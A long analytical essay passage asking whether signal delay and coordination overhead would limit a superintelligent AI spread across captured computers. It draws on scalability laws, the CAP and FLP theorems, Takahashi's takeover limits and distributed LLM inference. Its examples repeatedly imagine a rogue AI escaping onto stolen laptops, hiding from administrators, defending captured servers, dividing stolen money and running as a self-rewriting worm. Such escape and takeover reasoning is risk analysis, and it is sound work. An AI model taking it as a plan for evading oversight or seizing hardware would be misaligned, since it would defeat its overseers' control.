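The 22-millisecond figure is wrong. Light would need about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter of 12,742 kilometres, even if it could go straight through the rock. The error may come from using the radius, which light would cross in 21 milliseconds. *Zero Point Leet Seconds* (Pal, 2018) calculates that light would take 133.7 milliseconds to circle the equator, so getting halfway round would take 67 milliseconds, or 100 through fibre.

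Correcting the number doesn't settle the argument, because the two sides were imagining minds that think at different speeds, and each was right about the kind they imagined. The first person replied that 22 milliseconds is short only by comparison with human thought, at about 100 steps a second, and that light becomes very slow for a mind accelerated thousands or millions of times. At 100 steps a second, each step takes 10 milliseconds, so a 67-millisecond crossing gives an S of about 7. Sandberg's later post puts the brain's own ratio between 0.1 and 10, so a planet-wide mind at that speed would be within the brain's range, though near the upper end. At a million times that speed, S is about 7 million. By the end, the first person also agreed that data centres with huge numbers of AIs made sense and that the point about size applied mainly to "a single big global brain".

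### What animal brains add

The same commenter claimed that human, elephant and whale brains all stopped growing at around the same size because, in anything bigger, the loss of speed would outweigh the extra memory. But a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, an elephant's between 4 and 5, and a sperm whale's about 8. Stephen Wolfram makes a more modest version of the point in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). He observes that animals with smaller brains generally react faster, and expects a bigger brain to take longer to decide because it has more data to process. But animals with small brains usually have short nerves and light limbs too, so their quick reactions are weak evidence about thinking.

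James Ringo, Robert Doty and colleagues estimated in *Time Is of the Essence* (1994) that a typical insulated nerve fibre between the temporal lobes of a human brain delays a signal by more than 25 milliseconds. They conjectured that this delay is why the two halves of large brains specialize, with each half doing quick, intricate work by itself instead of constantly exchanging signals with the other. Samuel Wang and colleagues compared animals from shrews to whales in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (2008) and found that the fastest fibres carry signals across the cortex in one to five milliseconds. In large brains these fibres are thick, and they take up so much room that only a minority of fibres can be that thick.

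Many of the brain's long connections have delays of about 25 milliseconds. With Sandberg's one-millisecond step, that makes their S about 25, much higher than his overall figure of 1. People are evidently single minds anyway, so a mind apparently doesn't have to be synchronized in the sense that requires an S near 1.

### Fast parts under slow ones

Sandberg uses the brain to explain how a mind could outgrow the limit. Low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement quickly and largely on their own. Slower systems, each made up of many low-level ones, step in when something needs regulating. Conscious thought comes late, and people tend to credit it with things that faster systems did several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that a larger mind could have more such levels, with very slow ones at the top, and still remain a single mind. The slow top levels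 would do little harm because the lower levels would do most of the work.

How well this would work depends on how long each part of the AI can run without hearing from the others. Suppose an AI has clusters on every continent, and each works alone for a while, then queries the rest and waits 0.2 seconds for an answer. If it can work alone for 20 seconds, it spends 1% of its time waiting. If it can work alone for only one second, it spends 17%, and if it needs an answer every millisecond, it spends 99.5%. It can waste less time by switching to another job while it waits. One of Henson's readers suggested this, noting that Magellan's backers wouldn't have waited idly for three years until the ship came home.

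So the hierarchy can spare a spread-out mind most of the delay if its problems break into pieces that take seconds or longer. Defending fifty captured servers, each against its own administrator, is one such problem. The hierarchy helps much less with long chains of sequential reasoning, which would run best inside one cluster.

The top level of an Earth-wide hierarchy could collect reports and send out orders perhaps five times a second, assuming one round trip per decision. Getting distant parts to agree on something can take several round trips. Five times a second is extremely slow compared with the clusters below it, though about as often as a human makes decisions. Signal delay would therefore make such a mind slow against another AI on compact hardware, but wouldn't by itself make it slow against human opponents.

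The dilution argument applies only if the AI's top level is itself spread across continents, so that signals have to cross an ocean for every thought at that level. If the top level sits in one data centre, the AI is a compact mind with very capable subordinates, much like one that directs a botnet from a single place. Sandberg doesn't distinguish between these designs.

### One mind or a federation

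A critic could still object that the hierarchy keeps the system fast by giving up its unity. Sandberg's wording lends the objection some support. In 1999 he wrote that a hierarchy would allow "much larger minds". In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* he still speaks of a "unified larger system", but his example is a civilization, which is not obviously one mind. The civilization as a whole may find that the universe moves at a convenient speed, while its individual members find it frozen.

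The post also includes a calculation that makes the problem look worse for very large systems. A dense, fast computer produces more heat than its surface can shed, so a big one has to run slowly. In the design Sandberg considers, slowing the operations to about 3% of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, which lets the machine's radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The slower steps also allow each synchronized part to be larger, but only by a factor of about 32, so the machine ends up with roughly 30,000 times as many separately synchronized parts. It does more computing in total but is, as Sandberg says, "less unified". AI data centres on Earth use pumped coolant and don't face this exact trade-off, though heat is one reason they sprawl.

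*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent discussion of the question. It reports on a two-day meeting at MIT where about 25 researchers from astronomy, engineering, AI and other fields considered what an artificial mind powered by a giant black hole would be like, mainly to work out how a telescope might detect one. Signals between the parts of such a mind would take days to years, even at the speed of light. Curtis and colleagues suggest that this latency may matter more than available power in determining whether the system is "a coherent single intelligence" or "a looser federation of sub-minds".

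An AI that thought a million times as fast as a human and spread itself over the Earth would wait the equivalent of 28 hours for a one-way message by fibre. Relative to its speed of thought, it would be about as scattered as a human-speed mind whose parts were a light-day apart, which is near the bottom of the workshop's range.

Curtis and colleagues think that delay effectively forces any mind this large into a hierarchy, with fast controllers at the bottom, a few coordinators for each region and, if the mind cares about coherence, something that synchronizes the whole. Their rule for dividing the work is "map locally, reduce rarely", which means doing as much as possible on the spot and combining results only when necessary. This is very close to Sandberg's proposal. Curtis and colleagues allow that a coherent mind built this way might have no maximum size, as long as its architecture can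 keep adapting to longer delays.

Curtis and colleagues are less confident that a superintelligence spread across networked computers would stay coherent. They consider some methods well suited to long delays, including evolutionary search, in which many regions try out solutions independently and occasionally exchange the best ones, and collections of specialized models that exchange only occasional summaries. These methods cope with delay because the parts seldom communicate, but Curtis and colleagues say that the collections of specialists are "not ideal" for anyone who wants one coherent mind. They describe an alternative, a kind of ecosystem whose members sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. An ant colony or humanity as a whole can show this kind of collective intelligence. The two forms can also mix, they say, since a coherent mind might deliberately let part of itself act independently.

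All of this is informed speculation. The workshop didn't build or test anything, and its report gives no figure for how much delay a mind can tolerate before it counts as several. Sandberg offers one piece of evidence that unity is hard to destroy. People whose corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain, has been cut still experience themselves as one person. In laboratory tests, though, each half can respond to things that only it has seen. The halves also share a body and a lifetime of memories, and some deeper connections survive the operation, whereas two clusters in Frankfurt and Singapore would have less in common over time.

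To judge how dangerous a spread-out AI would be, it may be enough to ask how much one part can do before the rest can respond. At 50 times human speed, a cluster that reports something odd to the far side of the world gets a reply after the equivalent of 10 seconds. It can hardly go far astray in that time, so calling the whole system one mind seems reasonable. At a million times human speed, the wait is equivalent to more than two days, and the cluster has to use its own judgement about nearly everything. The slower layers can then influence it mainly by setting its goals in advance. Curtis and colleagues imagine a mind that works this way, with slower layers shaping the goals and incentives of faster ones.

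## Why adding machines can slow a shared task

Coordination can slow a mind made of many machines even when they are close together. A thousand computers in one room, where a signal crosses in well under a microsecond, can take longer to finish a job than a hundred would. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and one of their formulas quantifies the dilution argument's third premise, that coordination overhead outgrows the gain from added machines.

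### Amdahl's ceiling and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, wanted to show that building one faster processor was a better plan than connecting many. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions in working programs did "data management housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose system might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold any number of processors to five to seven times the speed of one. The paper contains no equations, but later engineers turned its reasoning into Amdahl's law:

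speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

N is the number of machines, and s is the fraction of the job that has to run one step after another. Suppose an AI needs ten hours on one cluster to plan a break-in, and one of those hours is reasoning in which each step depends on the last, so s is 0.1. Ten clusters finish the plan in 1.9 hours and a hundred in about 65 minutes, but a million clusters still need an hour. The speedup cannot exceed 1/s, which here is ten.

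Amdahl's law implies that a million machines won't make a mind think a million times faster, but it doesn't imply that adding a machine ever slows the task. The hundredth cluster still saves about three seconds. The law shows only diminishing returns, and premise 3 requires a stronger claim.

Two decades later, a team at Sandia National Laboratories got results that seemed to violate Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three programs that simulated a beam under stress, surface waves and an unstable fluid. Their sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8%, so by Amdahl's formula 1,024 processors should have run them roughly 110 to 200 times as fast as one. The team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

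The explanation is that the team made the problems bigger. People who get a faster computer seldom run the old problem in less time. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and the sequential parts, such as loading the program, stay about as long as they were. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and let the work grow:

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

Here s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine. If it is 5%, a thousand machines do 950 times as much work as one machine does in the same time. Put 5% into Amdahl's formula and a thousand machines are only about 20 times as fast. (The two fractions aren't quite the same quantity, since Amdahl's is a share of one machine's running time.)

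Both formulas are correct, and which one matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. If an administrator is about to disconnect it, the AI has a fixed job and a deadline, so Amdahl's ceiling applies. If it wants to search the world's software for security flaws, more machines can search more software. Captured hardware should therefore increase how much an AI can work on at once much more than it speeds up any single thought.

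Gustafson's result also has limits. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report, points out that scaled speedup avoids Amdahl's limit if each processor communicates only with its immediate neighbours. A simulated fluid fits this condition because each patch pushes only on the patches beside it, but a mind may not, because almost any fact can turn out to be relevant to any other. The report also points out that the amount of work often grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times as much work handles a problem only ten times as large.

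### Gunther's law

In both of these formulas, output keeps rising as machines join. Real systems sometimes get slower, and Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analysed a formula that allows for it, the universal scalability law:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N machines as a multiple of one machine's output. The number a stands for contention, the time machines spend waiting for something only one of them can use at a time, such as a file that locks while someone edits it, and b stands for the work of keeping the parts consistent with one another. When b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

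The last term comes from the number of pairs of machines, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N machines. If every pair has to swap updates, each new machine adds an exchange with every machine already there. Doubling the number of machines halves each one's share of the work but roughly doubles the number of others it has to exchange updates with. Gunther compares this to Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

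A job that takes 100 hours on one machine, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, takes about seven hours on 97 machines: about one for the divided work, five for queueing and one for exchanging updates. On 1,000 machines, it takes about fifteen hours, because the divided work takes only six minutes but queueing still takes five hours and exchanging updates takes ten. Output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b), which is about 97 machines here, at 14 times the output of one machine. At 1,000 machines, it has fallen to 6.6 times.

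| Machines | Gustafson, 5% sequential | Amdahl, 5% sequential | Gunther, a = 0.05, b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 92 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 9,500 | 9,025 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 950,000 | 20.0 | 0.01 |

This states the dilution argument exactly. A network of 9,500 machines gets no more done than one machine would alone, and a million laptops would take more than a year to finish the 100-hour job.

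The values of a and b are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a superintelligence. Engineers find them by fitting the formula to the performance of a particular program on particular hardware, and different software on the same machines can give very different values. Reducing b doesn't always help much. If b is a hundred times smaller, the peak comes at about 975 machines, but the maximum speedup rises only from 14 to 19 times because contention is then the main limit.

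A designer can also change which machines talk to each other. If 1,000 machines all communicate directly, there are 499,500 pairs, but if one of them coordinates the rest, there are 999 links. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for teams of AI agents, and reports that teams whose members picked their own tasks ran at a median of 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. A coordinator lowers b but can become a bottleneck, which raises a. Adding layers of coordinators eases the bottleneck and results in the hierarchy that Sandberg proposed for coping with signal delay.

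An AI also doesn't have to put every machine on the same job. Ten groups of 100 machines on ten unrelated jobs produce 144 times the output of one machine in total, whereas the same thousand machines on one job produce 6.6 times. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) applies Gunther's formula to the similar problem of dividing robots among tasks, some of which go worse with too many robots. Output falls only if a system keeps adding machines past the peak, and a capable AI could presumably measure its own output and stop. So although the formula gives good reason to think that one mind can't make much use of a million captured laptops, it gives little reason to think that capturing them would make it weaker.

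### What would make b zero

b is zero if the machines never have to keep shared, changing data consistent. Gunther gives parallel text search and read-only database queries as examples. Online reservation systems are among the worst cases, since two machines selling seats on the same plane each need an up-to-date record of what the other has sold.

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the theorem that a program can run on many machines without coordination, and still always reach the right result, if and only if it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them.

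Two routine jobs in computer systems illustrate this. One is detecting deadlocks, in which several programs wait for one another in a ring, so none can continue. A machine that has found the whole ring can report the deadlock immediately, because further information can only reveal more rings. The other is garbage collection, which means deleting stored objects that nothing refers to any longer. A machine with no record of a reference to an object can't safely delete it until it has checked with every other machine, since any of them may have one.

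An AI would have some tasks that any one machine can complete and others that need every machine. A captured computer that finds a working password can use it without waiting for the others. But the AI can't be sure that no administrator has noticed the intrusion until every machine has reported. Much valuable work is of the first kind, including searches for proofs, software flaws or drug molecules.

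*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome. Coordination is then necessary for commitments, the paper's term for choices that irrevocably rule something out. Electing a leader is a commitment because it excludes the other candidates, and so is closing the polls while ballots are still on their way. A superintelligence spread across many computers could therefore gather facts and try out ideas without coordinating them, and would need to coordinate only when it made a commitment.

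It is unclear how often a mind would have to coordinate. Ordinary thinking constantly revises earlier conclusions, which a monotonic program never does, so b is unlikely to be zero for a whole mind. Coordination can slow a system greatly even within a single computer. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite measurements in which leading storage systems for multiprocessor computers spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while a system redesigned to avoid it ran more than a hundred times as fast. The gain came entirely from better software, and a superintelligence could look for similar gains in its own design.

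### Agreeing on a decision while a link is down

The parts of an AI running in several places may also be unable to agree on what to do. Suppose an AI runs one cluster in Frankfurt and one in Singapore, and either can change their shared plan, which is to stay hidden. Then the connection fails, and Singapore has to decide whether to answer a suspicious administrator or attack. It can't tell whether Frankfurt has since changed the plan to "attack". It can follow the old plan and risk contradicting Frankfurt, or wait for a connection that may never come back.

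This is the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A system is consistent if it always answers as correctly as a single up-to-date machine would, and available if every request eventually gets an answer. A partition is a break that splits the network into groups. In a network that can lose messages, no system that keeps shared, changeable data can guarantee both consistency and availability. Gilbert and Lynch prove this in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* with essentially the Frankfurt and Singapore story. They add that the same thing can happen with every cable intact if messages can take arbitrarily long, because a slow message then looks just like a lost one.

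A second theorem assumes a much milder fault. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of machines that must agree on one of two options, such as "hide" or "attack". The network eventually delivers every message, and at most one machine may stop working, without warning. The machines have no synchronised clocks and no limit on how long a message can take, so they can't tell a stopped machine from a slow one. Fischer and colleagues proved that no procedure can guarantee that the machines will ever agree.

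The proof has two parts. The first shows that there is at least one set of starting votes from which either outcome is still possible. If five clusters each start with a vote, the possible sets of votes can be lined up so that each set differs from the next in only one cluster's vote. If the starting votes always fixed the outcome, then at some point in the line, changing one cluster's vote would change the outcome from "hide" to "attack". But that cluster may be the one that has failed. The other four would then have the same information in both cases and would have to make the same decision, which contradicts the change in outcome.

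The second part shows that an undecided group can always stay undecided. Whichever message is next in line, some order of deliveries lets it arrive while leaving both outcomes open. If delays keep producing such orders, the group can go forever without deciding, even though every message eventually arrives.

This is a less serious obstacle for a mind in several pieces than it first seems, because the pieces stay undecided forever only if the bad timing also continues forever. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't show such problems to be unsolvable in practice, and suggested asking only for a decision with probability 1, which random choices can provide.

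According to Gilbert and Lynch, networked machines can agree as long as fewer than half of them crash and the network eventually has a period when it delivers each message within a known time. To tolerate f crashes, the machines need f + 2 rounds of messages during that period. Five clusters that must tolerate two crashes would need four rounds. If a signal takes 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the world, four rounds take 0.4 seconds. That would feel like 20 seconds to a mind running at 50 times human speed, and like four or five days to one running at a million times human speed.

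Google's Spanner database shows how rarely the CAP theorem has to matter on a good network. Spanner keeps its data consistent across the world, and Brewer (2017), who works for Google and admits to some bias, estimates in *Spanner, TrueTime & The CAP Theorem* that it fails at most about once in 100,000 requests. In a real partition, it would still have to leave some requests unanswered. But Spanner uses Google's private network and carefully synchronised clocks, and an AI on stolen laptops would have neither. The AI would also have opponents, and any who controlled the cables could deliberately cause a long run of badly timed failures, which seldom happens by chance.

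An AI can prepare for this by deciding in advance what each part may do alone. Gilbert and Lynch call this approach segmenting. An online shop, for example, can let a shopping cart go briefly out of date while keeping its billing records always correct. Gilbert and Lynch also mention an airline system that can sell tickets from slightly old data while the plane is mostly empty, and needs exact data only for the last few seats. Similarly, the parts of the AI in Frankfurt and Singapore could each control half of its stolen money and spend that half without asking the other. They could also agree in advance that neither will attack while the link is down, which would keep them consistent but let anyone who cut the cable delay an attack.

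### Takahashi's limit on what copies can add

Takahashi combined these theorems with the speed of light in a paper first presented in Japanese in 2018. The paper comes closer than any other published work to a full version of the dilution argument, though it is more about power over rivals than clear thinking.

Takahashi starts with what he calls constraints on relative advantage. Among agents with similar amounts of matter and energy, the one that best predicts what the others will do has the advantage. Its predictions are useful only if they reach further ahead than a rival's reaction time and the communication delays on either side. A widely spread agent must therefore predict further ahead than a compact one to get the same benefit.

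In many problems, the work grows steeply with the number of things to consider, so Takahashi expects "generally only logarithmic utility" from more computing power. In a simplified game of chess where each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Each additional move of foresight takes ten times as much computing. A small lead in computing power therefore helps very little, and Takahashi concludes that a secure advantage requires exponentially more of it than rivals have.

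Takahashi next describes what he calls constraints on locality. The further apart an agent's main computing elements are, the more slowly it can respond as a unified whole. He argues that the agent can't escape these delays by stationing copies of itself near wherever it will need to react, because copies can share decisions only if they share information, and the CAP theorem and the result of Fischer and colleagues limit how quickly they can be sure of agreeing. An agent can therefore use only a limited amount of computing within a given response time, whether it has one body or many, so adding instances can't extend its advantage indefinitely.

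Takahashi distinguishes two ways an agent could still come to dominate everyone. In an "inward" intelligence explosion, it keeps redesigning its own hardware. The hardware can stay compact, but redesigning it takes physical experiments that more thinking can't speed up. In an "outward" explosion, the agent takes over most of the world's computers. He thinks this route requires "many stringent conditions" because it has to overcome both kinds of constraint. The captured machines are scattered, and owning most of them isn't nearly enough if the benefit is logarithmic. An agent with 90% of the world's computing has nine times as much as a single rival with the other 10%, which is slightly less than one tenfold step. It would need 99% to be about two steps ahead.

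He allows one exception, which he calls a "frozen accident". An agent might get a large lead by luck and use it to make that lead permanent before the others recover. Most fast-takeoff scenarios are roughly like this, with one company's AI pulling ahead for a few months.

### How far the argument reaches

The claim about logarithmic benefits has good evidence behind it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, steady improvement took exponential growth in computing. Ten times as much went with a gain of a third of a degree in the accuracy of three-day temperature forecasts. In chess it went with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and in Go with 246. (These are correlations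 over decades in which the programs also improved.)

But whether a benefit counts as logarithmic depends partly on how one measures it. Ten times the computing gives a program a lead of 242 Elo points, which means it takes about 80% of the points in a match, or four for every one its opponent gets. With 100 times the computing, it would take 16 for every one. By this measure, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the advantage by four, which is a much larger benefit than "logarithmic" suggests.

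Coordination causes further losses. With the illustrative a and b from earlier, a chess program could never get more than 14 times the output of one machine, however many it captured. That limit would add about 280 rating points, enough to score 83% against the same program on a single machine. This is a useful advantage in chess, but far less than someone might expect from a botnet of a million computers.

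An upper limit may also lie far above human ability. Thompson and colleagues report that by July 2021 the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest any human has reached. A player with that lead would be expected to score about 98% of the points, though the comparison is rough because programs and people mostly play in separate pools. Stockfish beats the best humans even though the number of possible move sequences grows just as steeply for it as for them.

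Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage as having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves" by one's opponents. Stockfish doesn't have that in chess, and no realistic AI would have it in the world, but an agent can win reliably without it. So we learn little about the danger by showing that an advantage can't grow indefinitely, since an AI would need only enough of an advantage to beat its actual opponents.

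If those opponents are human, they have the same problems in worse forms. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication. Machines can copy what they have learned directly to one another, but people have to rely on language and teaching. Five governments trying to agree on a response to an AI also face slow messages and partners who may not answer. Even a day would be fast for them, while five clusters can agree in less than a second when their network is working.

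The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the one Takahashi draws. They limit the response time that a system can guarantee, and he grants that a system can usually overcome those limits by waiting long enough. They also don't apply to work that needs no agreement. Hellerstein proves that the CAP trade-off arises only for tasks that fail the test for coordination-free work, so it doesn't affect copies searching for passwords or proofs. Takahashi says the CAP theorem allows a system at most two of its three properties. In *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012), Brewer called that version "always misleading" because it oversimplifies the tensions among the properties. Partitions are usually rare and short, and a system can make different trade-offs for different data.

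Takahashi's argument is strongest when the opponents are other AIs. If several companies run systems of similar ability, each in its own well-connected data centre, one that takes over a large number of scattered laptops gains little on the others. It would have more total computing power, but could use less of it within any short response time than the total suggests. This makes it less likely that one AI could dominate the rest by capturing hardware, but does little to protect people from any of them.

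### Does computational complexity rule out superintelligence?

A related objection has nothing to do with networks. Computational complexity theory describes how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For many problems it grows so fast that even a slightly larger case is hopeless. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this to argue against a fast takeoff. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam reasoned, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.)

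The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to such arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, first filling in the steps they leave out. For these arguments to work, most tasks that call for intelligence would have to be hard in the technical sense and solvable only when they are small. The best agent could then handle only slightly larger problems than everyone else, its rewards would be only slightly greater, and the effects of those rewards would stay small over time. Gwern thinks each step is doubtful or false.

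Hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but practical work seldom requires an exact solution or involves the worst case. The best-known hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million places that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two agents' computing times can grow at the same steep rate as a problem gets larger, even if one agent runs thousands of times faster because it has better code and specialised chips.

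Small advantages can also have large effects, especially when they add up. Gwern's example is the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating was 476 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak. By the standard formula, it would win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak and 99.8% of five-game matches. (This treats every game as a win or a loss, though many would be draws.) As for Naam's 70%, an AI could always make a successor as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. Gwern adds that if people could run millions of human-level minds on cheap hardware, the world would change enormously even if none of them could solve a harder problem than a person can.

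This refutes the claim that complexity theory alone makes superintelligence impossible or harmless. It doesn't show how capable an AI would be, and Gwern says that setting a limit would require a much more detailed analysis connecting computing power to performance on real tasks. Gwern also points out that a powerful agent isn't restricted to fixed resources, and could meet steep computing demands by using thousands or millions of times more computing power. This assumes that the added hardware can work together on one problem, contrary to the dilution argument. The assumption is reasonable for a company adding chips to a data centre, but may not hold for an AI on captured laptops.

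In a parable by Gwern, two worms debate whether a creature with more than 302 neurons could be any use. The worm who believes in smarter worms says their inefficiency won't matter "as long as the diminishing returns don't turn into negative returns". In Gunther's formula, returns do turn negative, at a point that depends on a and b. For a neural network, those values depend largely on how much data its parts exchange for every word it produces.

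## Running and training one neural network over slow links

How much a slow network delays a model split across machines depends on whether engineers divide it by layers or within layers, because this determines how often the machines must exchange data.

### Two ways to split a model

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds several consecutive layers and passes its results to the next machine in the chain, as the 125 laptops did in the earlier example. In tensor parallelism, every machine holds a slice of every layer. The machines work on the same layer at once, then have to add up their partial results before any can continue. Leading language models are transformers, in which each layer has one part that draws on earlier tokens and another that processes each token separately. The machines normally combine their results after each part, so every layer requires two exchanges.

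Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, has 80 layers and represents each token between layers as a list of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes each. Its 70 billion weights, also at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes, so ten machines with 14 gigabytes apiece can just hold them. Suppose a signal takes 50 milliseconds to get from one machine to another, which is the delay of 10,000 kilometres of fibre or of a shorter route with slow equipment.

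If the ten machines split the model within layers, each token needs 160 exchanges, which take 8 seconds. If each machine instead holds eight whole layers, each token needs nine hops down the chain and one back to the first machine, where work on the next token begins. These ten hops take half a second.

| Delay between machines | Split within layers (160 exchanges) | Ten pipeline stages (10 hops) |
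|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds (one data centre) | 0.8 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds |
| 5 milliseconds (one region) | 0.8 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 50 milliseconds (between continents) | 8 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Inside a data centre, tensor parallelism is worth its many exchanges because ten machines can each do a tenth of the work on a token at the same time. But it is so sensitive to slow links that engineers in practice confine it to a single node or other tightly connected machines, according to *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

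A pipeline works over longer distances, but only one of its machines can work on a given token at a time. A longer pipeline can hold a bigger model, but it can't run a given model faster than one equally fast machine with enough memory. An AI that splits itself over slow links therefore gains memory from each captured machine but doesn't run any faster.

### Delay, bandwidth and batches

One token's activations in this example are 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Home connections usually upload more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 30 megabits per second, sending the activations takes about 4 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 50 milliseconds to arrive. Ten times the bandwidth would save less than 4 of those 54 milliseconds, so for a model writing one token at a time, travel time matters far more than bandwidth.

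The machines also need time to compute. To produce a token, each one has to read all the weights it holds from memory. A good gaming graphics card reads about a terabyte per second, so 14 gigabytes take 14 milliseconds, and the whole chain takes 140 milliseconds. With the network delays, each token takes about 0.7 seconds. An ordinary laptop reads its memory perhaps ten times more slowly, so on ten laptops the reading would take about 1.4 seconds per token, longer than the network delays.

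Bandwidth becomes important when the prompt is long. The activations for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, total 1.6 gigabytes and take about 7 minutes to cross each link. If each machine waits for the whole prompt before passing anything on, crossing nine links takes over an hour. Forwarding the prompt in pieces lets all the links work at once, which keeps the total closer to 7 minutes. The machines keep their intermediate results for the prompt, so each new token afterwards again requires sending only 16 kilobytes over each link.

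A pipeline can also use its idle time to serve other conversations. Reading the weights takes most of a machine's time, and batching lets one reading serve many conversations at once. With 32 conversations in the example, each hop carries 32 tokens' activations, or about half a megabyte. Each upload now takes 140 milliseconds, and a full trip down the chain takes about 1.9 seconds. The system produces 17 tokens per second in total, up from 1.5 with a single conversation, but each conversation slows to about 0.5.

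Batching can't speed up one train of thought because each token depends on the ones before it. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question. At 1.5 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take almost two hours, while a data centre that produces 100 tokens per second finishes them in less than two minutes.

One technique does recover some of the lost time. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual gain at two to three times, with no loss of quality. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) gives a formula for how much link delay this saves on each token:

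saving = (N − 1) × t × (k − 1) / k

With ten machines, 50-millisecond links and an average of four guessed tokens accepted per pass of the large model, speculative decoding saves 338 of the 450 milliseconds that a token would otherwise spend travelling down the chain. But every guess, right or wrong, adds activations that have to cross the links. With batches of 32 conversations on 250-megabit links, Chen and colleagues found that speculative decoding cut total output from 95 tokens per second to 75, even after they discarded the least promising guesses. It therefore suits a single train of thought, which is limited mainly by delay, better than large batches, which are limited mainly by bandwidth.

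### The bandwidth argument

In LessWrong comments in 2023, an engineer who works on software for AI chips argued that it was technically impossible for a rogue AI to escape onto the internet without enormous improvements in algorithms, home computers or connections. The engineer, who had once found such an escape plausible, based the argument on the size of activations. They estimated that one copy of GPT-4 needed about 128 H100 chips. They argued that four thousand people with RTX 2060s, a mid-range gaming card from 2019, couldn't run even one copy at a usable speed, because the activations would have to pass through home upload links of 30 to 1,000 megabits per second. The result might be no faster than a single card with the rest of the model stored on its computer's solid-state drive.

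The conclusion about RTX 2060s is right for the largest models. Each card has 6 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 2 trillion weights at one byte each needs more than 330 cards. If each token has to pass through them one after another at 50 milliseconds per hop, one token takes about 17 seconds and a 100-token paragraph takes almost half an hour. A better layout might be several times faster but would still be very slow.

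The engineer's reason is only partly right. Activations add up to a lot of data when a model reads long documents or serves many conversations, but they are small when it writes one token at a time, and most of the time is then spent on network delay. Faster home internet would therefore help much less than the argument implies, and using fewer, larger machines would help much more. Ten graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory each can run the 70-billion-weight model at 1.5 tokens per second, which is slow but usable for many purposes.

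The comparison with a single card is also too pessimistic. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second, so a single card that must load 140 gigabytes of weights for every token takes 20 seconds per token, about 30 times as long as the ten-machine chain. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested real models and found that, at realistic network speeds, splitting a model across distant machines was at least ten times as fast as running it on one machine that kept loading weights from slower storage.

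*Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a LessWrong post, draws the opposite conclusion about escape. It predicts that hackers will soon build worms that run a large language model across the computers they infect. Such a worm could rewrite its own code when antivirus software began to destroy parts of it, and with enough computers it could run several models that helped one another spread. The post describes no worm that has done this. Its example is a model with 405 billion weights, which would fill about 200 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per weight. Twenty-six infected computers with 8 gigabytes each to spare could hold it, but at 50 milliseconds per hop they would produce less than one token per second. That may be fast enough to rewrite some code overnight, but it is too slow to respond well to a defender who is working on the same network at the time.

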